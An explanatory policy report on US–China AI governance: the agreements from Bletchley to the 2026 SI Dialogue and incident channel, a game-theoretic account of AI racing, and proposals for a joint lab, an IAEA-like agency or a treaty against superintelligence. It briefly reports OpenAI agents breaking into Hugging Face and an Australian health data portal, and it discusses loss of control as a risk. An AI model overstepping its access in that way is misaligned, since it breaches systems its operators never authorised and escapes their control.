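# Could the United States and China share authority over advanced AI? Proposals, Chinese regulation and the arms-control record

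## What sharing authority over AI would mean

Two governments share authority over artificial intelligence (AI) when they jointly make, check or enforce rules on it through a body or procedure. Governments that only talk about AI, or that regulate it at home in similar ways, do not share authority in this sense. At their 2026 summits, the United States and China agreed on a dialogue about AI risks and a line for telling each other about AI incidents, which Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced for the Chinese side. Nothing they have announced gives either government a say over what happens in the other's laboratories.

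### Why these two countries

Most of the world's capacity to build advanced AI is in the United States and China, but the United States has far more of it. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. An earlier Epoch AI count, of large clusters of AI chips in May 2025, put the US share at about three-quarters and China's at 15%. The two counts measure different things, so the gap between 15% and 10% doesn't show that China's share fell.

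Most notable AI models also come from the United States and China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, lists 50 notable models from American institutions in 2025, 30 from Chinese ones and 5 from South Korean ones. France, Canada and the United Kingdom had one each. Researchers pick these models by hand, so the count is a rough guide. The two countries' share is even larger when models are weighted by the computation that went into them. They account for nearly all of that computation in a chart that the writer Dror Poleg built from Epoch AI's database.

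An agreement between two governments could therefore reach almost every developer of the most advanced systems. Without one, neither country's laws bind laboratories in the other. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) similarly argues that neither country can fully deal with the risks alone.

A two-party agreement would leave out Taiwan, whose company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. The two parties are also unequal. Epoch AI puts the computing capacity of a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7% of that of the world's largest, in Tennessee. The government that is ahead may see little reason to share authority, and the other may suspect that any limit is meant to keep it behind. In the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President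 Biden, said Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

### Four terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-4 was one in 2023 but is far behind the frontier now. Mythos, from the American company Anthropic, was one when it appeared in the spring of 2026. Its ability to break into computer systems alarmed both governments and, the Los Angeles Times reported, helped revive the Trump administration's interest in an emergency channel with Beijing.

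Training compute is the total number of calculations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) counts models above 10²³ FLOP, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more to train. Nvidia's H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. At that speed, a thousand of them would reach 10²³ FLOP in 10²³ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 10³) = 10⁵ seconds, or about 28 hours. In practice they would take several times longer, because chips rarely run at their peak. Frontier models take hundreds or thousands of times as much compute.

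Training compute appeals to rule-makers because outsiders can estimate it even when a developer doesn't disclose it. According to Stanford HAI, analysts estimate it from the hardware used and how long it ran, or calculate the number of operations from the model's design and training data. If they can do neither, they infer a figure from the model's test scores. Comparisons between American and Chinese models based on these estimates remain uncertain because the American developers have not reported their figures.

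The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download and run it. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is an example. Many developers instead keep the parameters on their own servers and sell access. Stanford HAI counted 45 such models among the 95 notable models of 2025. The difference matters for any joint rule because a government can order a company to shut down a service but cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

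Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek did this openly in January 2025, when it trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on answers generated by its own R1 model. A developer can also train on the outputs of a competitor's model without permission. The second model gains ability with far less computation than the first needed, so a rule based only on training compute would understate what the second model can do.

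### The risks they might manage together

Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. Small-scale precursors have already occurred. OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Australia reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to the American state broadcaster VOA. A system that nobody could shut down would be far more serious, and neither government would gain from it. The two governments have not always agreed that the danger is real. People who attended the first official AI talks, in Geneva in 2024, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic. But in Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi Jinping told Donald Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control at all times, according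 to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, which drew on Xinhua's account.

In an AI-run cyberattack, a model finds the flaw, writes the code and carries out much of the intrusion with little human help. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave VOA the example of an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Both governments want their hospitals and power grids safe, but Werbach thinks neither is likely to give up its ability to exploit software flaws that the maker does not yet know about. American officials also see China as the source of the threat. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for Washington, called Chinese models "dangerous" and said an American technological lead was the best defence against them, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.

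A model could help with biological weapons by guiding an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. Veja lists this among the worries the two countries share. The most likely user is a small group that neither government controls, and an epidemic would cross borders, so the two countries have about as much common interest in preventing this as in preventing loss of control. National rules may not be enough, because if a company in either country released an open-weight model that gave such help, the other country's regulator could do very little about it.

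Military escalation is the danger that AI in the armed forces starts a conflict or makes one worse. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council describes one way this could happen. He says China's army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its opponents, and commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendation. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Liao admits that analysts still lack concrete scenarios for how an AI error would trigger a war. The case for this risk is the least developed of the four, though the two presidents have given it the most attention.

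Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that incidents could be either accidents during AI research or deliberate attacks that use AI. Joint arrangements should be easier to reach for accidents, since both governments want the same outcome. An arrangement on attacks would require each government to restrict a weapon it wants to keep.

### Six levels of joint arrangement

Governments can act together on these risks in many ways, which differ in how much authority each government gives up and who settles disagreements.

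| Level | What each government gives up | Who decides in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dialogue | Officials' time and some information | Nobody |
| 2. Notification of incidents | The option of keeping quiet about its own accidents | The government that has the incident decides whether to report it |
| 3. Parallel national rules with agreed content | The freedom to loosen its own rules when it likes | Each country's regulators and courts, for that country |
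| 4. Mutual inspection | Secrecy about the sites and records that inspectors may see | The two governments together; either can refuse and leave |
| 5. Standing body with binding powers | The last word on whatever the body covers | The body, by its voting rule |
| 6. Joint ownership of the technology | Sole possession of the technology and sole control over its use | The owners' board |

Only levels 4 to 6 involve shared authority in a strong sense. As of early December 2026, the two governments are at levels 1 and 2, and part of level 2 is still only planned.

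Dialogue requires little of either country and binds neither. In Geneva the Chinese side soon turned the conversation to American export controls, and the talks had no rule or chairman to keep them on topic. But dialogue can yield information. Former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) value the talks for the insight they offer into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, which also gives Beijing a reason to say little. Not long ago, official American thinking went little further than dialogue. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), written at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, gave Washington several options for next steps with China, all of them forms of dialogue: talks on military AI, a leaders' summit, and semi-official and unofficial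 meetings with more technical experts.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the two governments could notify each other of serious AI incidents, each would need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report them. The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notification, and probably assign technical staff to the work. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country, while Chan would look for serious physical or economic harm. An agent that broke into a foreign server without causing damage would therefore meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. Under either threshold, the government facing embarrassment over an incident would also decide whether it qualified, so the other government might never learn of a case it should have been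 told about.

At level 3, the two governments draft the content of a rule together, and each then writes it into its own law and enforces it on its own companies. No joint authority remains after the drafting. Both countries might, for instance, require developers to test whether a frontier model can help someone make biological weapons before they release it. An American agency would judge the American tests and a Chinese agency the Chinese ones, and each government would accept the other's results without checking them. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes one such subject, what developers must do before they release a system, in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?", Caixin, 2026).

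Officials have come close to level 3 but have not reached it. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Bessent expects the two sides to "exchange best practices" for testing advanced models before release, which is dialogue about a level 3 topic. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that after the Shenzhen meeting Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and of working with Xi on "reasonable regulations". On the same trip he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as quoted by VOA. A joint rule could perhaps be consistent with both statements, but no one has published a draft.

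The two governments' agreements on military AI are better described as results of dialogue than as level 3 arrangements. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons, and by Bessent's account Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should take part in any major military decision. Both agreements resemble level 3 in that each side applies the same promise to itself, but they concern the governments' own forces and put no duty on any developer. The second appears in no written statement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

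Mutual inspection is the first level at which each government lets the other check its compliance. The United States and the Soviet Union began inspecting each other's missile sites in 1988. Under an AI agreement, inspectors would check data centres, chips, records of training runs and test results. They could establish facts but could not order either government to act. If they found a hidden training run, the two governments would have to settle the matter themselves, and the injured side's last resort would be to leave the agreement. Inspections could also expose trade secrets or military work at data centres that train civilian models.

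A standing body with binding powers could set a ceiling on training compute, license large training runs or order a halt. If the United States and China were its only members and had one vote each, it could decide only what both already accepted. Binding an unwilling member would require a tie-breaker, such as a neutral chair or the votes of other states, and neither government seems likely to let a tie-breaker decide a question of national security. Governments can also disable a body they have come to dislike by withholding what it needs to operate. Both countries belong to the World Trade Organization, whose appeals body issued binding rulings. The United States refused to approve new judges, and by December 2019 too few remained to hear a case.

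Joint ownership goes furthest, but only if the shared project replaces the national ones. Each government would then depend on the other for the technology itself, and the two could disagree, as any joint owners might, about what to build, who may use it and for what. If they ran a common laboratory, as some proposals have it, while their national companies carried on as before, each would give up less than at level 5. The United States and China already jointly own a project in another field, as two of the seven members of the organisation that owns ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Unlike a member leaving ITER, which cannot take the reactor with it, a partner that left a joint AI laboratory might well take a copy of the model.

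## What the two governments have agreed so far

Almost everything the United States and China have agreed about AI is recorded in readouts, the separate summaries each government gives of the same conversation. A point that appears in both readouts can fairly safely be called agreed. If it appears in only one, or if an official mentioned it on television, the other government can deny it with little consequence.

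### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima, 2023–2024

The first text on AI risk that both governments endorsed was the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union adopted on 1 November 2023 at a British summit on AI safety. The signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, and promised to work together to identify the risks, but they took on no legal duties. Wu Zhaohui, a Chinese vice-minister of science and technology, spoke on the first day. On the second day the United States, Britain and a smaller group of mostly allied governments, without China, backed testing of new models by governments as well as developers. The next two summits produced no text that both countries accepted. China did not join the ministers' statement in Seoul in May 2024, and the United States refused to sign the declaration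 in Paris in February 2025.

On 15 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside in California and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. According to the American readout, the talks were meant to address the risks of advanced systems and improve safety. The Chinese readout only listed an intergovernmental dialogue on AI among several new channels, so each government could bring its own agenda to the first round.

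That round took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, both technology specialists, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. The Americans wanted to compare how each government judged and managed the dangers of advanced AI, and they complained about China's misuse of the technology. They had announced beforehand that export controls were not up for negotiation, but the Chinese delegation objected to the controls and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. The two governments published separate accounts and no joint text.

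No second round of talks took place under Biden, although China's readout of Jake Sullivan's visit to Beijing in August 2024 listed one among the next steps. Neither government explained why. The most likely reason is that Washington wanted to discuss risk without discussing chips, while Beijing saw the chip restrictions as a large part of the problem. The US presidential election that autumn can't have helped, because Chinese officials had little reason to begin serious work with an administration that was about to leave.

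Other contacts on AI continued. In 2024 the two countries co-sponsored each other's resolutions in the UN General Assembly. The American resolution, in March, was on safe and trustworthy AI, and the Chinese one, in July, was on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. Neither is binding. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

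The statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons is the firmest item the two governments have agreed on, because both published it in nearly the same words and it concerns a specific decision. It covers only that decision, so either country could still use AI to interpret early-warning data, pick targets or advise the person who decides. The United States made no new concession, since its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already committed it to keeping a human in the loop. The statement was a bigger step for China, which had not publicly made this commitment before. The leaders did not define "human control" or set up a way to check compliance.

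### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

Talks on AI then lapsed for well over a year. When Donald Trump met Xi in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, Xi named AI among several fields where the two countries might cooperate, but they did not announce a dialogue.

The two governments agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, confirmed this on 19 May when asked at his daily briefing, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He spoke of constructive exchanges between the leaders but gave no date, agenda or list of participants. The South China Morning Post (2026) called it a formal dialogue on improving the governance of AI. On 17 May, the White House had announced in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026)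 that the two countries should build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and that Xi would visit Washington in the autumn.

A rough date emerged only in July, when Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that officials would meet before Xi's visit on 24 September. It would be the Trump administration's first AI dialogue. Asia Times (2026) expected the talks to focus on the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property. The two governments have some common interest in the risks, but intellectual property is largely an American complaint about Chinese companies, and probably includes distillation. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and that they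 also expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI.

The September talks were part of a trade negotiation. On the weekend before the summit, Bessent met a Chinese team led by He Lifeng, the vice premier who handles economic relations with Washington. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the AI discussions as part of the economic and trade consultations. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), Bessent focused on setting up a channel for AI incidents.

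This arrangement differed from Geneva, where security officials had faced a diplomat. Bessent and He are far more senior and already meet regularly, so they can settle things that Chhabra and Yang could not. But they also bargain over tariffs and other trade disputes. An official asked for a concession on AI safety in that setting can easily ask for something commercial in return, which the Americans had tried to prevent in 2024.

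Trump showed little interest in new rules before the summit. He wrote on social media that "super intelligence" would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China took the same position. Weeks earlier he had asked American AI companies not to slow down, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi's published remarks do not quite support Trump's claim about China's position. Xi said the two countries had the capability and the responsibility to manage AI for good and keep it under human control. At the White House on 24 September he also said that they should draw on each other's strengths in AI and stop guarding against each other, according to the Chinese account reported in Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. His White House remark was presumably a polite objection to American export controls.

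### The White House and Chinese texts of September

Each government published its own list of results. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), at 11.29 pm on Friday 25 September, Washington time. The Chinese list came out a little over four hours later, on Saturday afternoon in Beijing. Its official English version, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), includes AI as the seventh of eight points.

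The American wording in the table below is from the fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the same American sentences alongside the Chinese ones.

| Subject | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
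| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" for "SI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish a bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | The same, with "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No such point |

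The passages are so alike that officials must have worked from a common draft, but some differences remain. According to the White House, the dialogue already existed in September, while the Chinese ministry said the two sides had only agreed to create it. Bessent's later remarks fit the Chinese version better. In November he told an audience in New York that the two countries were still setting it up, according to Shi and Liu (2026), in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*.

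Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, so both governments evidently count an earlier one, probably the Bessent–He talks of the previous weekend. They differ on when the next one was due, since an October meeting would have satisfied the American text but not the Chinese one. The ministry's English version uses "exchange", which could describe any conversation, but Xinhua's Chinese-language text uses *duihua*, its word for the dialogue itself, so a Chinese reader would expect the new dialogue to hold a session in November.

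The two governments disagreed publicly over what to call the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes it sound fake, and after the talks he wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new term. China's foreign ministry said in a statement, quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, that it attached importance to the American position and "respects the US side's wording". Mint noted that the ministry neither confirmed nor denied what Trump had said about Xi. The ministry continued to use "artificial intelligence" in its own list. Respecting the American wording does not mean adopting it, so only the American side supports the claim that the leaders agreed on the term.

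The name hardly matters for a dialogue, but it could matter in a binding rule. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, while researchers normally reserve the word for systems far more capable than people. If a future agreement required each government to report "SI incidents", one of them could argue that an accident with an ordinary model didn't count. A definition would solve the problem, but neither September text has one.

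Both texts also leave out how the channel would operate. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for it or what each government would have to tell the other. The summit's trade results were much more specific. The two leaders had chartered a Board of Trade in May, and by the September summit the White House had announced that it was operating. Through it, the governments agreed to more favourable tariff treatment for $30 billion of non-sensitive goods in each direction. The two governments can therefore set up a joint body in about four months when both want one. In the same period, the AI dialogue moved from an agreement to talk to having a name and a month set for the next exchange.

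The Chinese list ends with a military item outside the eight points. The two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Such a memorandum might help if an AI system caused a dangerous encounter between ships or aircraft, but the item does not mention AI.

Trump played down the wider significance of the AI agreement right after the summit. He said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he was not looking to "open it up" to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The analysts CBS News cited saw no major breakthrough in Washington but thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

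### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, nine days before Trump and Xi met again, Bessent described the dialogue to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a private organisation in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his prepared text, in which he said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected an exchange on "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", as well as the one on testing models before release. He also warned listeners to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

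Neither testing nor human judgment appears in the September texts. Bessent said he expected the two sides to discuss both, but he spoke only for Washington. Shi and Liu, writing for Xinhua, reported his remarks about shared risks and misunderstandings but left out testing and the warning about illusions. That omission doesn't prove that Beijing opposes an exchange on testing, but so far only an American speech has put testing, the most substantial item, on the dialogue's expected agenda.

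Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the Chinese account, Xi repeated his September line that AI should stay under human control. The next day Bessent told CNBC about the much more specific understanding on military AI, which is that humans must be involved in major military actions. He counted it among the main achievements of Trump's Asian trip, according to a Reuters report in Military Times. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks contains the understanding.

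The scope of the understanding is uncertain. VOA describes it as covering military decisions made using SI, without limiting it to major ones. Armies make many decisions with the help of software, and a promise about all of them would be far more demanding than a promise about launching an attack. It is also unclear what counts as human involvement. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a target chosen by a machine is involved in the decision, but few people would say the officer controls it.

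The understanding goes further than the 2024 Lima statement by covering conventional weapons, but it is weaker in every other respect. In Lima the leaders spoke of human *control*, and both governments published the sentence. The Shenzhen wording comes from one American official's description of a private conversation. His account is plausible, since such an agreement would fit what Xi has repeatedly said about human control. But Xi's published remarks are general enough to fit many other agreements, and they commit the Chinese army to nothing in particular. Until Beijing publishes something similar, the understanding is best treated as an American report of what Xi accepted.

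Trump's talk of "joint guardrails" after meeting Xi is hard to reconcile with his remarks to the APEC summit that week. VOA reported that he rejected "globalist regulation" and "anything to control or stifle" AI, and promised to block rules that would destroy its potential. He also called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that people had to watch.

Trump may have meant both. He usually uses "globalist" for international institutions, and he could reject rules from a world body while accepting a few that he had negotiated with Xi himself. But the phrase "anything to control" makes this harder to believe, because a guardrail is a means of control. His position had also changed since September, when, according to the Straits Times, he was reluctant to add any guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. He may have moved towards regulation, or he may have been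 speaking to different audiences.

### The dialogue, the channel and the Miami summit

It is unclear whether the SI Dialogue met in November as planned, partly because it depends on what counts as a meeting. The Korea Times thought that the White House's "next exchange" probably meant the Trump–Xi conversation in Shenzhen. If so, the two governments kept to their timetable. Under the Chinese-language text, officials should have held a session of the dialogue itself, but as of early December 2026 no separate meeting of officials has been confirmed. Bessent had said only that the Shenzhen summit would "advance" the dialogue, and VOA's report on the results of the trip does not mention a session.

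Neither government has publicly identified who will operate the incident channel. The September texts don't name an office in either capital that would send or receive a warning, and Bessent did not name one in the passages of his speech that the Straits Times quotes. His department negotiated the channel, but it does not supervise AI developers and would depend on other agencies to learn of an accident. Neither government has given a date for the channel to open. Almost seven weeks after the Washington summit, Bessent said the two sides "had agreed" to establish it, which only repeats the September promise.

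Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time this year at the December summit of the Group of 20 large economies, which Trump is hosting at his Doral resort in Miami. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reported in September that both leaders had confirmed the meeting, although the Chinese list of results is slightly more cautious, saying that they "intend" to attend each other's summits. Neither source lists any AI business for the Miami meeting. Trade is likely to take up much of the conversation, because the tariff truce extension that Bessent announced around the time of the September summit lasts only two months beyond 10 November.

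## The case for a shared authority

People who want Washington and Beijing to go further than a dialogue and an incident channel mostly cite the danger of a race. They argue that each government rushes its AI programme because it fears the other will develop advanced AI first, and that both then run a risk neither would have chosen. An example with invented numbers shows why this reasoning leads to a body that can check on both countries.

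### Why fear keeps a race going

Suppose each country can either race or restrain itself by training new models only as fast as it can make them safe. The payoffs below are illustrative, and higher numbers are better. Where only one country races, its payoff is listed first.

| What the two countries do | Payoffs if racing carries no danger | Chance of a catastrophe | Payoffs with a catastrophe that costs each country 10 |
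|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 3, 3 | 0 | 3, 3 |
| One races alone | 4, 1 | 0.15 | 2.5, −0.5 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 0.2 | 0, 0 |

If racing carries no danger, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 points instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the other races. So both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises do little to prevent it, because a country gains by breaking its promise even when it is sure the other will keep theirs. An authority would have to punish racing with a penalty larger than the 1 point a country gains by it.

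With the possibility of a catastrophe included, a country that races alone has an expected loss of 0.15 × 10 = 1.5. This leaves it with 2.5, less than the 3 it would get by holding back. But a country that expects its rival to race still does better by racing too, since it gets 0 rather than −0.5. Its own racing raises the chance of a catastrophe from 15% to 20%. This lowers its expected payoff by 0.5, less than the 1 point it gains by not falling behind.

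Neither country now wants to race for its own sake, but each will if it is afraid enough of the other. If p is one government's estimate of the probability that the other will hold back, then holding back is worth 3p − 0.5(1 − p) and racing is worth 2.5p, so holding back is better only if p is above one half. An authority could solve this assurance problem mainly by inspection, which would give each country good evidence about the other. It would not need to force either country to act against its own interests.

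Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a race to superintelligence is "lose-lose", but that each side may still fear the other will cheat unless there is a credible threat of detection. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone.

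In the example, each country needs a confidence of one half, but that level depends on how bad it is to be left behind. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) think that coming second could mean annihilation in a war against an opponent with unbeatable AI-powered forces, and that a country falling behind would be tempted to attack before it was too late. If being left behind were 4 points worse in the example, each country would have to be 90% sure that the other would hold back before doing so itself.

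The argument also depends on how dangerous leaders think racing is. With these payoffs, racing alone is worthwhile unless the chance of a catastrophe is above 10%. A leader who put it at 5% would expect a payoff of 3.5 from racing alone and would be back in the prisoner's dilemma. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of the AI researchers who responded gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Trump, who calls AI "almost completely good", would presumably give a much lower figure. Two governments that disagree this much about the danger would expect different payoffs from racing, and inspection alone would not restrain the one that thinks racing is safe.

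The example treats each country as a single player, although companies make most of the decisions. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that the race "is not a law of nature" and that the companies had chosen it, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. If he is right, each government could slow its own companies by law. But Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause would last longer, probably a couple of years, before a developer in another country caught up. An authority that began with the two countries would eventually need some control over AI development in other countries.

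### Three proposals

Supporters of a shared authority disagree about what it should do. Goldstein and Salib want the two governments to jointly own a laboratory. According to *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty to halt the most advanced AI development.

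| | Joint laboratory | IAEA-like body | Treaty against superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | April 2025 | May 2026 | November 2025 |
| Members | The United States and China | Many countries, including China, under American leadership | The United States and China on the council, with as many other states as possible |
| Powers | To build the model that both countries use | Unspecified, perhaps common safety standards | To ban large training runs and some research, and to track chips |
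| Voting | No rule proposed | No rule proposed | Both council members must agree |
| Inspection | None proposed | No rule proposed | Permanent at declared data centres, by agreement elsewhere |
| Sanctions | None proposed | No rule proposed | From trade restrictions to military strikes |

### The joint laboratory

Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, want both countries to get the most powerful AI at the same time. They think an agreement to go without it would be much harder to reach than nuclear disarmament was. A country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on housing or health care, but giving up advanced AI also means giving up the cures and wealth it might bring.

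Unlike missiles, software costs almost nothing to copy, so the country in the lead could bring the other level by sharing its model. But neither government could tell whether the other had shared its best one. Goldstein and Salib therefore want a joint laboratory that is better than any other. As long as the laboratory stays ahead, each government knows that it has the best model.

To create it, the two countries would merge a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one, for instance OpenAI with DeepSeek, and both governments would put their AI investment into the project. The laboratory would train one base model, then train it further, or fine-tune it, into American and Chinese versions that suit each country's politics and values. The partners would then not have to agree on what the model may say about Taiwan. But developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse dangerous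 requests, so each government could weaken the safeguards in its own version.

The two countries would also get roughly equal shares of inference compute, the computing power used to run models. Washington would find this very hard to accept. If the split covered all the computing power that Epoch AI counts in the two countries, the American share of the world total would fall from 72% to 41%, and China's would rise from about 10% to the same level. But Goldstein and Salib's argument may not require exact equality. Their example of a hopeless position is a country with 10,000 times less computing power than its rival, while the United States now has about seven times as much as China.

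If the two governments only promised to share models, either could also run a better project in secret. Goldstein and Salib raise this problem and propose a joint laboratory to solve it. A secret project would probably fail because it would have to beat the best researchers of both countries, who would have the world's largest stock of AI chips.

This reply is good if the secret project belongs to an outsider, but weaker if it belongs to one of the owners. An owner could take the laboratory's latest model, train it further in a military data centre and get slightly ahead using few resources. The owner's researchers at the laboratory would also bring home what they had learned. Goldstein and Salib welcome such leaks between the partners because they help both countries keep up, but they would help a secret project just as much. Without inspections, each government would still have to guess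 what the other was doing.

A more modest joint project would be easier to protect from spies. The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* proposes an AI safety institute that both countries would fund, modelled on a research institute for complex systems that the United States and the Soviet Union founded in 1972. Some officials feared espionage then too, but the institute did only non-secret research and spying never became a major problem. Scientists already publish most work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, so a safety institute would have few secrets to lose, while the joint laboratory would have the most valuable secret in the field. But the safety institute would have no authority over any developer.

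Goldstein and Salib expect their proposed joint laboratory to be safer than two competing ones, because neither country would need to cut its safety work to keep up. Scher and colleagues doubt this is enough. They think nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, so even a careful joint laboratory could build one it could not control. They would consider a globally monitored development project only after researchers had a long record of solving alignment problems, which might take decades.

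### A body like the IAEA

OpenAI has argued for an agency like the IAEA since May 2023, when its leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed one. The agency could inspect AI systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment, according to RFI's *ChatGPT team calls for global watchdog to oversee superintelligent AI* (2023). Altman repeated the idea in New Delhi in February 2026 and added that the body should be able to respond quickly to new circumstances, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

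Hours before Trump met Xi in May 2026, Lehane suggested to reporters in Washington that governments could create the body by connecting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US Commerce Department's AI testing office, with the safety institutes that other countries are setting up. His version includes China but is vaguer about the body's powers. The American office tests models but cannot give developers orders. A network of such offices might produce common tests, which would help governments write similar rules at home, but governments would need a treaty to give it any power to inspect or restrict.

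The real IAEA, which grew out of a 1953 American proposal, gives some idea how the missing rules might work. Its 35-member board decides most questions by majority, so no single country can block a finding. In June 2025 the board found that Iran had broken its obligations, with the United States voting in favour and China against. But the agency has little power over its most powerful members. The United States and China, as recognised nuclear-weapon states, choose which of their own sites its inspectors may visit. If the board finds a breach, it reports the case to the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto. An AI agency on the same pattern would constrain other countries far more than the United States and China, which build nearly all frontier models.

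China would worry that the stronger party could take control of the body. Lehane wants the United States to use its technological lead to set up the system, and an American-led agency might write standards that suit American companies. OpenAI itself has an interest in common standards. Claims Journal notes that the company accuses Chinese developers of distilling American models into cheaper rivals with fewer guardrails, and common standards would make it harder to compete that way.

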